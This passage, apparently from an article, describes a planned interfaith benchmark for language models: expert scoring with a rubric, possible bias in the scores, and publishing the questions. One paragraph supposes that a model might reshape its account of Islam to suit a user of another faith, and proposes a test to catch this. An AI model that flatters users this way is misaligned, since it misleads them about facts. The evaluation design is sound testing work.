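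The project may still be at an early stage. The American Council of Learned Societies supported a graduate fellow's summer work on it. Its record of the fellowship, ACLS (2026), describes a "planning and development project". The fellow was to write a white paper on how well existing models understand interfaith matters.

In the interview, Rubens, the institute's executive director and the project's lead investigator, compares the benchmark to a multiple-choice test with "three and a half right answers". She wants 25 to 50 experts, including clergy, academics and educated lay leaders, to score the models' answers with a shared rubric. They would say whether each answer is accurate, and perhaps what it omits and how they would improve it. Their scores could eventually help train a model judge.

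This would give the benchmark far more human scoring than most tests so far. The question about omissions would also identify accounts that are accurate but incomplete. If the experts marked each error as too strict or too liberal, the institute could calculate signed error with little extra work.

Experts who specialise in interfaith work may prefer conciliatory answers, and a judge trained on their scores would learn the same preference and might then reward hedging. Rubens acknowledges that the project is normative and will reflect the institute's values. Recruiting some scholars who are sceptical of interfaith dialogue would help show how much those values affect the scores.

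Rubens also raises the possibility, which none of the controls above covers, that a model may change its account of one religion to suit a follower of another. She asks whether a Catholic, a Jew, a Muslim and a Baptist would get different answers if they each asked what heaven is like in Islam. Testers could vary only the religion that the user mentions and compare the signed errors. If the model's accounts made Islam sound more like Christianity when the user was a Christian, the model would be flattering the user, and a test that never mentioned the user's religion would miss this.

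The institute plans to publish the questions and rubric so that others can repeat the test in other languages and add other religions. They could then also add the controls for Western tilt, but the published questions could end up in models' training data. The institute could avoid most of that problem by keeping some questions back for version 2.0, which Rubens says it is already considering.
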